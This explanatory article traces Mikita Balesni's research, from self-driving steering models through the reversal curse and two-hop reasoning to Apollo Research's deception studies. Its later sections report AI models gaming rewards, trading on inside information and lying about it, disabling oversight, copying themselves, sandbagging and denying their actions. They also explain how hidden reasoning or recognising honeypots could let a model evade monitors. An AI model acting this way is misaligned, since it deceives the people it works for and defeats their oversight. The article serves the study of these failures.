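# Mikita Balesni's path from the MATS program to Apollo Research

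## From self-driving research in Tartu to the MATS program, 2022 to 2023

Mikita Balesni is an AI safety researcher who works on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Balesni wrote a master's thesis on self-driving cars at the University of Tartu, Estonia, in 2022, then entered AI safety through MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors. There Balesni worked with Owain Evans and helped discover the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A" from it. In 2023 Balesni became a founding member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and had left it by early 2026. Almost all of Balesni's research has several authors.

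### Basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Because they do not write its behaviour line by line, the outcome can surprise them. They therefore run evaluations, which are tests designed to measure what a model can do or tends to do. A model's abilities and tendencies can differ. For example, it may be able to write a convincing scam e-mail but refuse nearly every request for one.

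An evaluation is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it will in use. This is why safety researchers care about situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of whether people are training, testing or using it. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), which Balesni co-wrote, sets three conditions for situational awareness. The model must know in technical detail how people develop models like it, be able to recognise which stage of that process it is in, and know that these facts apply to itself. The paper illustrates the third condition with Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. A model could likewise know a lot about safety tests without connecting any of it to its own situation. If it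 did make the connection, it could behave well in tests and differently after release.

Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. It matters for safety because people can read it. Berglund and colleagues did not let their models use it at test time, because they were worried that a model could work out how to pass a test without writing any reasoning that human overseers could read.

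### The Tartu thesis and the steering paper

Balesni's thesis, *Energy-Based Models for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, is dated 8 August 2022. Tambet Matiisen supervised it. He led the technical side of the university's Autonomous Driving Lab, according to the author notes in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020). *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, by Balesni, Tampuu and Matiisen, followed from the same project in January 2023. The thesis and one online copy of the paper spell the author's name Mykyta Baliesnyi, while the preprint server arXiv now lists the paper under Mikita Balesni, so both names refer to the same person.

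"End-to-end" driving replaces the usual separate programs in a self-driving car with a single neural network that turns camera images into a steering command. The common training method is behavioural cloning, in which the network learns from recordings to reproduce what human drivers did. A simple version outputs one number, the steering angle, and training shrinks the gap between that number and the human's. This can go wrong when there are two good answers. If half the recorded drivers passed a tree in their path on the left and half passed it on the right, a network that can output only one angle may compromise between the two and steer toward the tree.

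An energy-based model avoids the compromise by scoring candidate steering angles. The network E takes the camera image o and a candidate angle a, and returns a number, the energy, which is low when the two fit well. The software scores many candidates and picks the one with the lowest energy, â = argmin E(o, a). Steering left of the tree and steering right of it can both have low energy, while steering straight at it has high energy. In the paper, Balesni and colleagues used 512 candidates spread evenly from about −250 to 250 degrees of steering-wheel angle, roughly one per degree.

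During training, the network scored the whole grid of candidate angles plus the angle the human driver chose. Softmax, a standard function, turned the energies (with their signs flipped) into probabilities, and each training step raised the probability of the human's angle and lowered that of the others. According to Balesni's thesis, this method treats an angle half a degree from the human's as just as wrong as one far away. Balesni speculated that this was one reason the steering was jerky.

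For the thesis, Balesni tested the models in a Lexus RX 450h on a 4.3 km rally track at Elva, in both directions. The models were trained on 460 km of human driving, mostly on quiet gravel roads, with another 80 km held back for checks. None of this driving took place on the test track. The network controlled only the steering, while the speed came from a recording of a human driver, reduced to 80% because full speed felt too dangerous with the weaker models. A safety driver took the wheel when the car seemed about to leave the road, and the main measure of driving ability was the number of these interventions.

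Balesni trained three versions of the energy-based model and three of an ordinary regression model (the kind that outputs a single angle), each from a different random starting point, and gave each version one drive. The energy-based versions needed 12, 5 and 5 interventions, and the regression versions 5, 8 and 16. The average distance between interventions was about 1,380 metres for the energy-based models and 1,100 for regression. In the abstract, Balesni concluded that the simple energy-based variant "performs slightly better and is more stable". The evidence for this is thin, because the best version of each type needed five interventions and most of the gap comes from one poor regression model. The counts also exclude interventions at junctions, because Balesni had trained the models only to follow a road.

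The two types differed most visibly at junctions. The regression models regularly swerved toward side roads, as one would expect from a network that blends "go straight" with "turn". The energy-based models drove smoothly through the same junctions.

The energy-based models produced jerkier steering commands than regression did. Balesni measured this with whiteness, W = √((1/D) Σ(δP/δt)²), where δP is the change in steering angle between two decisions, δt is the time between them and D is the number of decisions. Higher values mean jerkier steering. The energy-based models' commands scored between 203 and 244 degrees per second, against 80 to 96 for regression. Balesni tried penalizing large changes in the energies from one camera frame to the next. This lowered whiteness to about 60, but driving got worse as the penalty grew: 7 interventions at strength 10, 9 at strength 30 and 18 at strength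 100.

In the thesis, Balesni also checked whether any measure computed on recordings could predict how a model would do on the road, and found no statistically significant correlation. Prediction error on the recordings had a correlation of −0.05 with the distance driven between interventions. There were so few drives that only a strong correlation would have been statistically significant.

Balesni and colleagues returned to the Elva track over several weeks in September 2022 to run a better-designed comparison, which they presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. They added two baselines. A classification model sorts steering angles into 512 bins and picks the most likely one. A mixture density network outputs several bell curves over the possible angles, and the car follows the centre of the most likely curve. Both baselines can represent two good answers at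 once, so they help separate the effect of energy scoring from the effect of allowing more than one option. The researchers also tested two smoother energy-based variants, one with the frame-to-frame penalty and one with "soft targets", which give partial credit to angles within about five degrees of the human's.

The researchers used about twenty trial runs to choose the best model of each type, then tested each chosen model in four drives on four days. They dropped each model's worst drive to allow for bad weather and differences between safety drivers, which left about an hour of driving per model.

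| Model | Interventions per drive | Whiteness of commands (°/s) | Whiteness at the wheels (°/s) | Swerves at side roads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | 1.66 | 48.76 | 27.54 | 89% |
| Energy-based | 2.33 | 165.82 | 32.05 | 44% |
| Classification | 3.00 | 210.60 | 45.77 | 44% |
| Energy-based, frame penalty | 3.33 | 111.30 | 41.03 | 66% |
| Mixture density network | 3.66 | 35.49 | 25.59 | 33% |
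| Energy-based, soft targets | 4.66 | 56.78 | 36.12 | 39% |

Regression now ranked first, with five interventions in its hour, and the standard energy-based model second, with seven. The authors saw this more as a failure of the energy-based model to show any clear benefit than as a win for regression, which seems right given how much the classification model's three drives varied (1, 7 and 1 interventions). In a simulator built from recorded drives, regression had no crashes and the energy-based model averaged 1.67. These results closely matched the road results, though the authors had picked the recording that agreed best with the road tests.

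The thesis results slightly favoured energy-based models, but the paper's did not. A likely reason, though neither text gives it, is that the thesis averaged over three versions of each model, including the regression version with 16 interventions, while the paper compared only the best of each type. The best of each type had already been level in the thesis.

The finding about side roads held up when Balesni and colleagues counted swerves at three difficult spots over three drives, with a slight swerve counting as half. Regression swerved on eight of nine passes, but this had little effect on the total. Their explanation was that following a road with steering alone rarely offers two good choices. The robot-arm tasks on which energy-based models had done well involved at least two dimensions of movement and actions whose distribution was less bell-shaped. On an ordinary stretch of road,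 the regression model's assumption of a single right answer is correct, and probably lets it learn from less data. Neither smoothing method helped passengers. Both made the steering commands less jittery, but the car's steering hardware already filtered out most of the jitter, and interventions increased.

### Reasons for turning to AI safety

No account by Balesni of the decision to change fields has been found, but a short, undated statement on the Future of Life Institute's page *Mykyta Baliesnyi* describes Balesni's interest in AI risk. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, lists Balesni in its *AI Existential Safety Community*. The statement gives Tartu as Balesni's organisation and cites a paper from December 2021, so the interest may well predate the thesis. Balesni wrote of wanting humanity "to keep existing and live better with time", and described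 AI as a key threat to that, both directly and because it could make other threats worse. Balesni gave a similar motive on a smaller scale in the thesis introduction, which cites the 1.35 million people who die in car accidents each year and argues that safe self-driving cars could save many of them.

Balesni named two research interests in the statement. The first was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system tries to infer a demonstrator's goal from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning, the method in the driving work, only copies the demonstrator's actions. People can refine the inferred goal by answering questions about their preferences, but their answers take time to collect, so Balesni wanted to reuse what the system learned from one round of questions to reduce the number needed in the next. The second interest was getting language models to do what people intend without long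 prompts. Prompts use up some of the limited amount of text a model can process at once, so Balesni proposed training their contents into the model piece by piece.

### Entry into MATS

MATS originally stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. The program was first called SERI MATS because it began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022) announced the winter cohort in *SERI MATS Program* on 8 October 2022, about when the Elva tests ended. They described it as a joint project of SERI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $2,047,268 for the program's third cohort that month. By the following winter's call, *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, the organisers were calling it "MATS (previously SERI MATS)".

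Applicants chose a mentor's research agenda and answered that mentor's selection questions, which Kidd and colleagues warned could be quite hard. Owain Evans was one of the 17 mentors they listed. Successful applicants did a training program and a research sprint online, then did research in person in Berkeley, California. Mentors picked the initial topic and met their scholars for an hour or two a week, and scholars were supposed to gradually take over the direction of their own work. Stipends were $6,000 for the training and $16,000 for the research phase. MATS reports that the final cohort had 58 fellows, with six weeks online and two months in Berkeley.

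Balesni describes the role as that of a MATS scholar working with Evans. However, MATS names four fellows on its page for the reversal curse paper, Lukas Berglund, Meg Tong, Max Kaufmann and Asa Cooper Stickland, and includes Balesni only in the list of authors. It does the same on its page for *Taken out of context*. The omission does not show that Balesni was outside the program. Berglund and colleagues thank SERI MATS for extensive support throughout the project in the acknowledgements of *Taken out of context*, and Balesni's profile on The Org, a company directory, includes safety research at SERI.

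Balesni's MATS cohort is inferred from Stickland's. MATS's profile *Asa Cooper Stickland* puts Stickland in the Winter 2022 cohort under Evans, and Stickland's CV gives the dates as January to July 2023, for a project on situational awareness that led to the two papers written with Balesni. Those dates are consistent with Balesni's road tests in Tartu in September 2022 and affiliation with Apollo Research on *Taken out of context* in 2023. If the inference is right, Balesni was in the program alongside Marius Hobbhahn, whom MATS lists among that winter's alumni and who later founded Apollo.

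## Research with Owain Evans on what models learn from training text, 2023 to 2025

At MATS, Balesni joined a group under Owain Evans that studied how language models can use facts that appear only in their training data. The group published two papers in September 2023, one on out-of-context reasoning and one on the reversal curse. Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Evans published a paper on two-hop reasoning in November 2024 and later revised it heavily. All three papers list Balesni's affiliation as Apollo Research.

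### Out-of-context reasoning

Out-of-context reasoning means using facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt. Suppose a company describes a new safety test in a research paper, and the paper ends up in a model's training data. If the company later runs the test with no mention of the paper in the prompt, a model that uses the description to pass is reasoning out of context. Berglund and colleagues saw this ability as a building block of situational awareness, because a model could use it to exploit a test on the first attempt. They wanted to measure an ability that grows smoothly with model size, so that results from small models could give some warning about larger ones.

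The researchers invented seven chatbots for the experiments. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Quokka always replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of these chatbots, without examples of their responses, and then asked the models to answer as one of the chatbots. A prompt might name Pangolin and ask about the weather, but it never mentioned German.

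The first attempt, fine-tuning on 300 copies of each one-sentence description, failed. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the right kind of answer at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference Berglund and colleagues attributed to noise. They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. Examples of other chatbots doing other tasks did not help without the paraphrases.

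With both paraphrases and examples, accuracy on one prompt rose from 10% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 37% for the largest. Meta's LLaMA-1 models also improved with size. Small models did worse even when the description was in the prompt, so part of this trend is unrelated to recalling training text. Pangolin, the paper's main illustration, was one of the hardest cases, and the largest GPT-3 model never answered in German on the same prompt. That model's 37% average came mostly from Quokka (100%), antonyms (70%) and calling codes (60%).

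A harder version required models to combine facts from two sets of training documents. One set linked the fictional company Latent to Pangolin, and the other linked Pangolin to German. The prompt then asked for the answer of "Latent's AI assistant". The best model scored 9%. With one prompt, however, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless they combined the two facts.

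Balesni designed and ran two of the paper's experiments. The first compared reciting a chatbot's description with acting on it. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions about as well as possible, but they improved much less at following them. The second tested whether a model learns which sources to trust. GPT-3 read conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two made-up outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, it also saw which description was correct. When TechNews was right for 75%, 90% or 100% of those 40, the model repeated TechNews's version for 92%, 100% and 98% of the remaining chatbots. When the outlets were equally reliable, it did so for 60%. The model only had to state the description, so the result does not show that it would act on the better source.

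Korbak built a toy case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. LLaMA-7B wrote film reviews and was rewarded by the formula R = sentiment + 10 × German, where sentiment ran from 0 to 1 and German was 1 if the reply was in German. Models that had not been trained on text about Pangolin learned to write positive reviews and levelled off at a reward of 0.94, never finding the German loophole by trial and error. Models that had been trained on that text found the loophole through it, soon answering in German 88% of the time and averaging a reward of 9.16.

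These are small, artificial tests, and the models already knew how to do the tasks from their original training. Berglund and colleagues cautioned that even near-perfect scores would not show a dangerous form of situational awareness. Evans, Balesni and others later tested situational awareness more broadly with the Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), a set of questions about what models know of themselves and their circumstances.

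### The reversal curse

Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland discovered the reversal curse while working on the chatbot experiments. The group had fine-tuned a model on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014". Given the opening "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called", the model did not produce his name. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is a separate paper on this failure. Max Kaufmann, Balesni, Stickland, Korbak and Evans also worked on it, and Lukas Berglund designed the two main experiments.

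In the main test, GPT-3 was trained on facts about invented celebrities, with each fact worded 30 different ways. The name always came first in some facts ("Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*"), and the description always came first in others. The researchers then asked the model about each fact in both directions.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
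| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model could have learned something about the reverse direction without giving the correct name enough probability to output it. To check this, the researchers compared the probability each model gave to the correct name after a description with the probability it gave to a random name from the same data. They found no statistically significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuned models, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Neither adding more data nor including other facts in both orders helped. The models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure lies in what they store during training.

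Balesni and Stickland also designed the first version of an experiment that trained models on instructions for answering questions. Llama-1 models trained on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" later gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, but they did so less than 7% of the time when the instructions put the answer first, as in "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]".

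In the best-known result, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent (such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) 79% of the time, but when given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. The 33% covers only the 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly. The researchers also counted the reverse question as a success if any one of ten attempts was correct, so the gap is if anything larger than it looks.

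OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could explain some of its failures. Berglund and colleagues therefore tested Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and found the same pattern. A more serious difficulty is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. That text probably contains few sentences that start with Mary Lee Pfeiffer and then name her son. If the reversal curse is real, this scarcity would cause failures, but the celebrity test cannot show that it did, and the researchers called their conclusions from the test tentative.

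The experiment with invented celebrities avoids this problem but used fine-tuning, which could work differently from a model's original training (pretraining). Berglund and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found the same complete failure in models they trained from scratch. They also cite Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training examples affect a model's output and found that examples in the matching order have far more effect than those in the reverse order. People also find it harder to recall things backward, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human case as stark as the models' near-zero scores.

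They tentatively attribute the reversal curse to how GPT-style models are trained, which is to predict the next word from the words before it. Training on "A is B" therefore adjusts the model to produce B after A, but does not reward it for producing A after B. Later work supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns to fill in missing passages using the text on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. The paper's modified fine-tuning method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

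In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-word prediction but trained models on each text both forward and backward, preserving the word order within names and other chosen phrases. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argued that collecting more text would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order.

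### "The Two-Hop Curse" and its revision

Answering the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. Lennon is the bridge entity, the answer to the first step and the starting point of the second. A model using chain of thought writes Lennon's name before it answers. Without chain of thought, it has to find and use the name internally, which is called latent reasoning. Famous examples are poor tests of this because the model's training text probably mentions *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together often enough for the model to link them directly.

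In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans used invented facts to rule out such shortcuts. Balesni and Korbak contributed equally. The researchers created 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth, and put the two facts of each chain in separate training documents. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers, so that the models could learn to answer them. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts, and the researchers tested the models on questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

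Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct answered questions about the single facts perfectly. It also did well on the two-hop questions when it could first write that Russ is married to Hay. When it had to name the city immediately, it scored 0%, and on average it gave the correct city no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B also did no better than chance.

In the 2024 version, Balesni and colleagues suggested on this basis that language models lack a general ability for latent two-hop reasoning. They had also tested nine leading models on real facts and found that, without chain of thought, the models got every question wrong in more than half of the categories. Such a limit would have been good news for safety, since a model that cannot combine facts without writing out its reasoning would have to plan in text that people can read.

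The authors then posted a notice saying that recent research contradicted some of the paper's key claims. In September 2025 it returned under the title *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, with a new experiment and a much more cautious conclusion. Its four findings depend on where the model learned the two facts:

| How the model got the two facts | Two-hop accuracy without chain of thought |
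| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | 0% |
| The same, with changes to training meant to help | No improvement |
| Both in one fine-tuning document, or both in the prompt | Above zero |
| One from fine-tuning, one from pretraining | About 20% |

The changes to training addressed two possible causes of failure. A language model processes text through layers in sequence, so it may have stored the fact it needs second in a layer too early to use it. Balesni and colleagues forced the model to store the facts in the right order, but this did not solve the problem. The model may also have failed to represent the bridge entity internally, so they added a weighted penalty for this to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The added penalty fell to zero on the training examples, but the model did not learn to represent the bridge entity in new ones.

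The result for facts in the same document is weak evidence of reasoning. If Russ, Hay and Showing always appear together, the model can learn to associate Russ with Showing and skip Hay. Placing facts about ten other chains between the two facts lowered accuracy to chance, although the model still gave the correct answers more probability than random ones. In an online discussion of the revised paper, one of its authors agreed that success with facts in the same document is probably not true reasoning.

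The new experiment is more convincing. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on facts linking fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created Nadia's favorite language. The model had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, but it could not have seen him linked to a person who does not exist. Across 17 such datasets, it recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, so it combined the facts in just under a third of the cases where it could probably recall both. The new fact always came first in the chain, so the experiment does not show whether a model can combine the facts when the old one comes first.

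Balesni and colleagues suggested an explanation for the original failure. From "Russ is married to Hay", the network learns to produce Hay as an output. To find Hay's birthplace, it needs Hay as an input, and the internal form that suits one role may not suit the other. Chain of thought solves this because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back. The explanation does not cover why one fact from pretraining is enough for the combination to work, and the researchers said that result surprised them.

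They concluded that the test itself can produce both success and failure on such questions. They also doubted that trivia is a good stand-in for the reasoning that matters most for safety, because a model planning to deceive its testers may have the relevant facts in front of it and would not need to retrieve two obscure ones. They suggested testing directly whether AI agents can complete harmful tasks without chain of thought. In the online discussion, a reader replied that one messy result was no reason to give up on simple experiments, since there might be other failures as clear as the reversal curse. One author granted that the team, which had expected such a failure here, might have "over-updated a bit".

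### Later tests of latent reasoning

How well models combine real facts depends heavily on the kind of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts in about 80% of cases when the entity linking them was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

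Newer models do much better. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built questions from facts that are unlikely to appear together, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-hop questions, they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%, respectively.

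The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, which lets the network do more computation before answering but contains no reasoning. Without filler, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 17%. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. He put the chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated Gemini's score at a little under 10%.

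In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors measured latent reasoning on 43 sets of tasks, including mathematics and coding. They estimated how long a person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing without chain of thought. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. The figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019, and on that trend would reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

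OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached that level already. Rohan Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, cites early indications of a 30-minute figure and at first suspected that the model had seen the test problems in training. Subramani therefore wrote new questions and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One group started from a city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model had to count the letters in that surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The versions differed in how directly they identified the city, Belgrade:

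| How the question identified Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimated Astra's limit at four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. This was an informal test with 24 questions, but the differences are large, and Astra never did worse than Sol.

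Subramani's proposed explanation is that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its internal results through the same layers more than once. It can then use a fact retrieved late in one pass to look up another fact in the next. This would fit earlier evidence about why ordinary models struggle. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which networks retrieved the bridge entity but their later layers often failed to use it. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reports signs that a model without chain of thought must learn each fact twice, once for each hop.

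But looping alone may not be enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small models on invented facts. An ordinary looped transformer answered almost none of the two-hop questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in two-hop training examples. They then designed looped models that feed the bridge entity into the second pass in the same form as an input word, which is close to the step that Balesni and colleagues thought was missing. Two of three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the final answers. When the models had to predict every word, as language models normally do, accuracy rose and then fell.

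Two-hop reasoning also seems to need a lot of training. Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the data required grew exponentially with the number of hops. For *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave them very simple two-hop questions about birth years, with all the facts in the prompt. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

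## Testing models for deception and scheming at Apollo Research, 2023 to 2025

Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch in London on 29 May 2023. A longer version of the announcement lists eight starting members, including Balesni as a research scientist. The others were Marius Hobbhahn (chief executive), Lee Sharkey, Chris Akin, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Beren Millidge (who soon left) and Jérémy Scheurer (who was due to join a few months later).

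The founders concentrated on deception, which they defined as a model appearing aligned while hiding from its overseers that it is not. They considered this a crucial part of many scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe. They also expected good detection methods to help researchers check whether an alignment technique had worked, and to give lawmakers and AI companies concrete examples of failures. Apollo called its approach "narrow and deep", while ARC Evals, an older group now called METR, was testing for a wide range of dangerous abilities, such as self-replication and acquiring resources.

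Apollo Research's starting agenda was half interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, and half behavioural evaluation. A 2023 job advertisement named Balesni and Scheurer as the leaders of the evaluation work, with advice from Hobbhahn. They planned to split deception into the abilities it requires, including situational awareness, which Balesni had just studied with Evans, and to track how each ability grew as models improved. The announcement compares this to pointing out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. *Scheming research*, a list of Apollo Research's findings, later reported that the organisation's tests of such precursors had limited power to predict how models did on its scheming tests.

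The founders expected that sufficiently capable models would be able to fool every behavioural test, so evaluators would eventually need access to a model's internals. They also promised to say so publicly if their tools proved inadequate.

### Deceptive alignment, scheming and safety cases

A deceptively aligned model, in the narrow sense, would have goals its developers did not intend and behave well during training to keep those goals from being changed, so that it could act on them later. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) defined scheming more broadly, as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals at any time. Their definition includes a model that picks up a conflicting goal from its instructions after release. It excludes a model that openly pursues the wrong goal, which people could notice and correct, and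 a model that says something false by mistake.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophe in a given use. The developer first specifies which outcomes would be unacceptable, then argues that the system will not cause them.

### The insider-trading study, 2023

Balesni co-authored the evaluation team's first widely noticed study, a simulation in which GPT-4 traded stocks for a firm. The researchers put the model under different degrees of pressure and gave it invented inside information about a company. GPT-4 traded on the information, which would be illegal in reality, and did not tell the firm. According to Apollo Research, the model did this consistently, and it "doubles down" when asked directly about the trade.

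Members of the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce demonstrated the behaviour at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the BBC reported in *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. A workshop at the ICLR machine learning conference later accepted the paper for an oral presentation, according to Apollo Research's first-year review (2024).

Apollo presented the result as a case of a model deceiving people while trying to be helpful. It showed that GPT-4, a model on the market in 2023, could deceive the people it was working for without being trained to. It is not evidence that GPT-4 had a lasting goal of its own, since the scenario supplied both the pressure and the temptation.

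### Safety cases for scheming, 2024

Balesni was the first author of the safety-case paper, which appeared in November 2024. The co-authors included Evans and Korbak from the earlier research and people from Redwood Research and the UK AI Safety Institute. They broke the risk into three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

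The vertical bar means "given that". Balesni and colleagues did not think anyone could yet put reliable numbers into this formula. Its use is that a developer can make the whole product small by showing that any one factor is small. They proposed three main arguments and two supporting ones:

| Argument | Claim | Evidence needed | A key assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheming inability | The model cannot scheme | It fails tests of the reasoning that scheming requires | It is not failing on purpose |
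| Harm inability | It could scheme but could not cause a catastrophe, even with no safeguards | It fails tests of sabotage, hacking and similar abilities | The tests cover every serious route to harm |
| Harm control | Safeguards would stop it | The safeguards hold up against a team trying to defeat them | The team is better at this than the model |
| Alignment via evaluation (supporting) | Tests would reveal scheming before release | It behaves well when offered tempting chances to misbehave | It is not behaving well only for the test |
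| Alignment via training (supporting) | The training is unlikely to produce a schemer | The training lacks features that produced signs of scheming elsewhere | Researchers have checked most such features |

To scheme, a model must be able to work out that someone with different goals oversees it, and to respond by playing along for a while, evading the oversight or trying to change the overseer's goals. Balesni and colleagues distinguished visible reasoning of this kind, which a monitor can easily spot in the model's output, from obfuscated reasoning, which is in the output but disguised, and hidden reasoning, which the monitor never sees. Reading a model's output works as a safeguard only while the model is limited to visible reasoning. The two-hop experiments that Balesni published the same month were about one small part of hidden reasoning.

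All the arguments from inability depend on the model performing as well as it can. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging. The main remedy the paper discusses is to fine-tune the model on examples of excellent performance on very similar tasks. Once it learns to do well on those, it should have difficulty faking failure on the test. This works best for short questions, because each step in a long task can lead the model further from anything in the examples. The remedy fails if the examples came from a model that was itself sandbagging.

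For harm control, the paper describes a contest between two teams. A blue team explains its safeguards, a red team proposes attacks on them, and a judge decides which attacks are fair and serious enough to test. The developer releases the model only when the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts. Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to show that a red team is better at defeating safeguards than the model is. For now, the red team has some advantages, since it can try again after failing and may know the company's security procedures. But a red team employed by the developer may not want to delay a release, so Balesni and colleagues suggested including outsiders such as government institutes.

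They thought it was too early to rest a safety case mainly on evidence that a model is aligned. Such evidence can come from honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave that are meant to look real. A scheming model might pass because it recognises the honeypot, a problem that more realistic honeypots would solve. Even with realistic honeypots, it might pass because it believes the opportunity is too risky, or because it misbehaves so rarely, say once in 10,000 chances, that a short test would miss it while a long deployment would not.

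The authors concluded that developers had not yet confidently met many of the assumptions. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) later built tests for the scheming-inability argument, five on getting around oversight and eleven on situational awareness. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, and found no concerning results in the models they tested. The argument weakens as models improve and no longer applies once a model passes the tests.

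### In-context scheming, December 2024

Apollo published tests of six leading models on 5 December 2024, as OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. Balesni co-authored the study, which Alexander Meinke, Bronson Schoen and Scheurer led, according to the summary *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways*. The tests were for "in-context" scheming, where the model learns from the material in front of it both its goal and that someone wants something different. In many of the tests, the researchers strongly urged the model to pursue a goal, gave it tools for handling files and running code, and let it find out that the goal conflicted with what its developers or operators wanted.

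Some models responded by turning off oversight, altering data, trying to copy themselves or underperforming on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke also described models lying about their actions when questioned. In some runs, o1 kept up its denial through several follow-up questions. It was generally the most prone to scheming, and GPT-4o the least. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, an interview with Meinke, the host Nathan Labenz put the rate at roughly 1% to 10% in most conditions. Labenz said that GPT-4o showed none of the behaviours and that models from Google and Anthropic fell in between.

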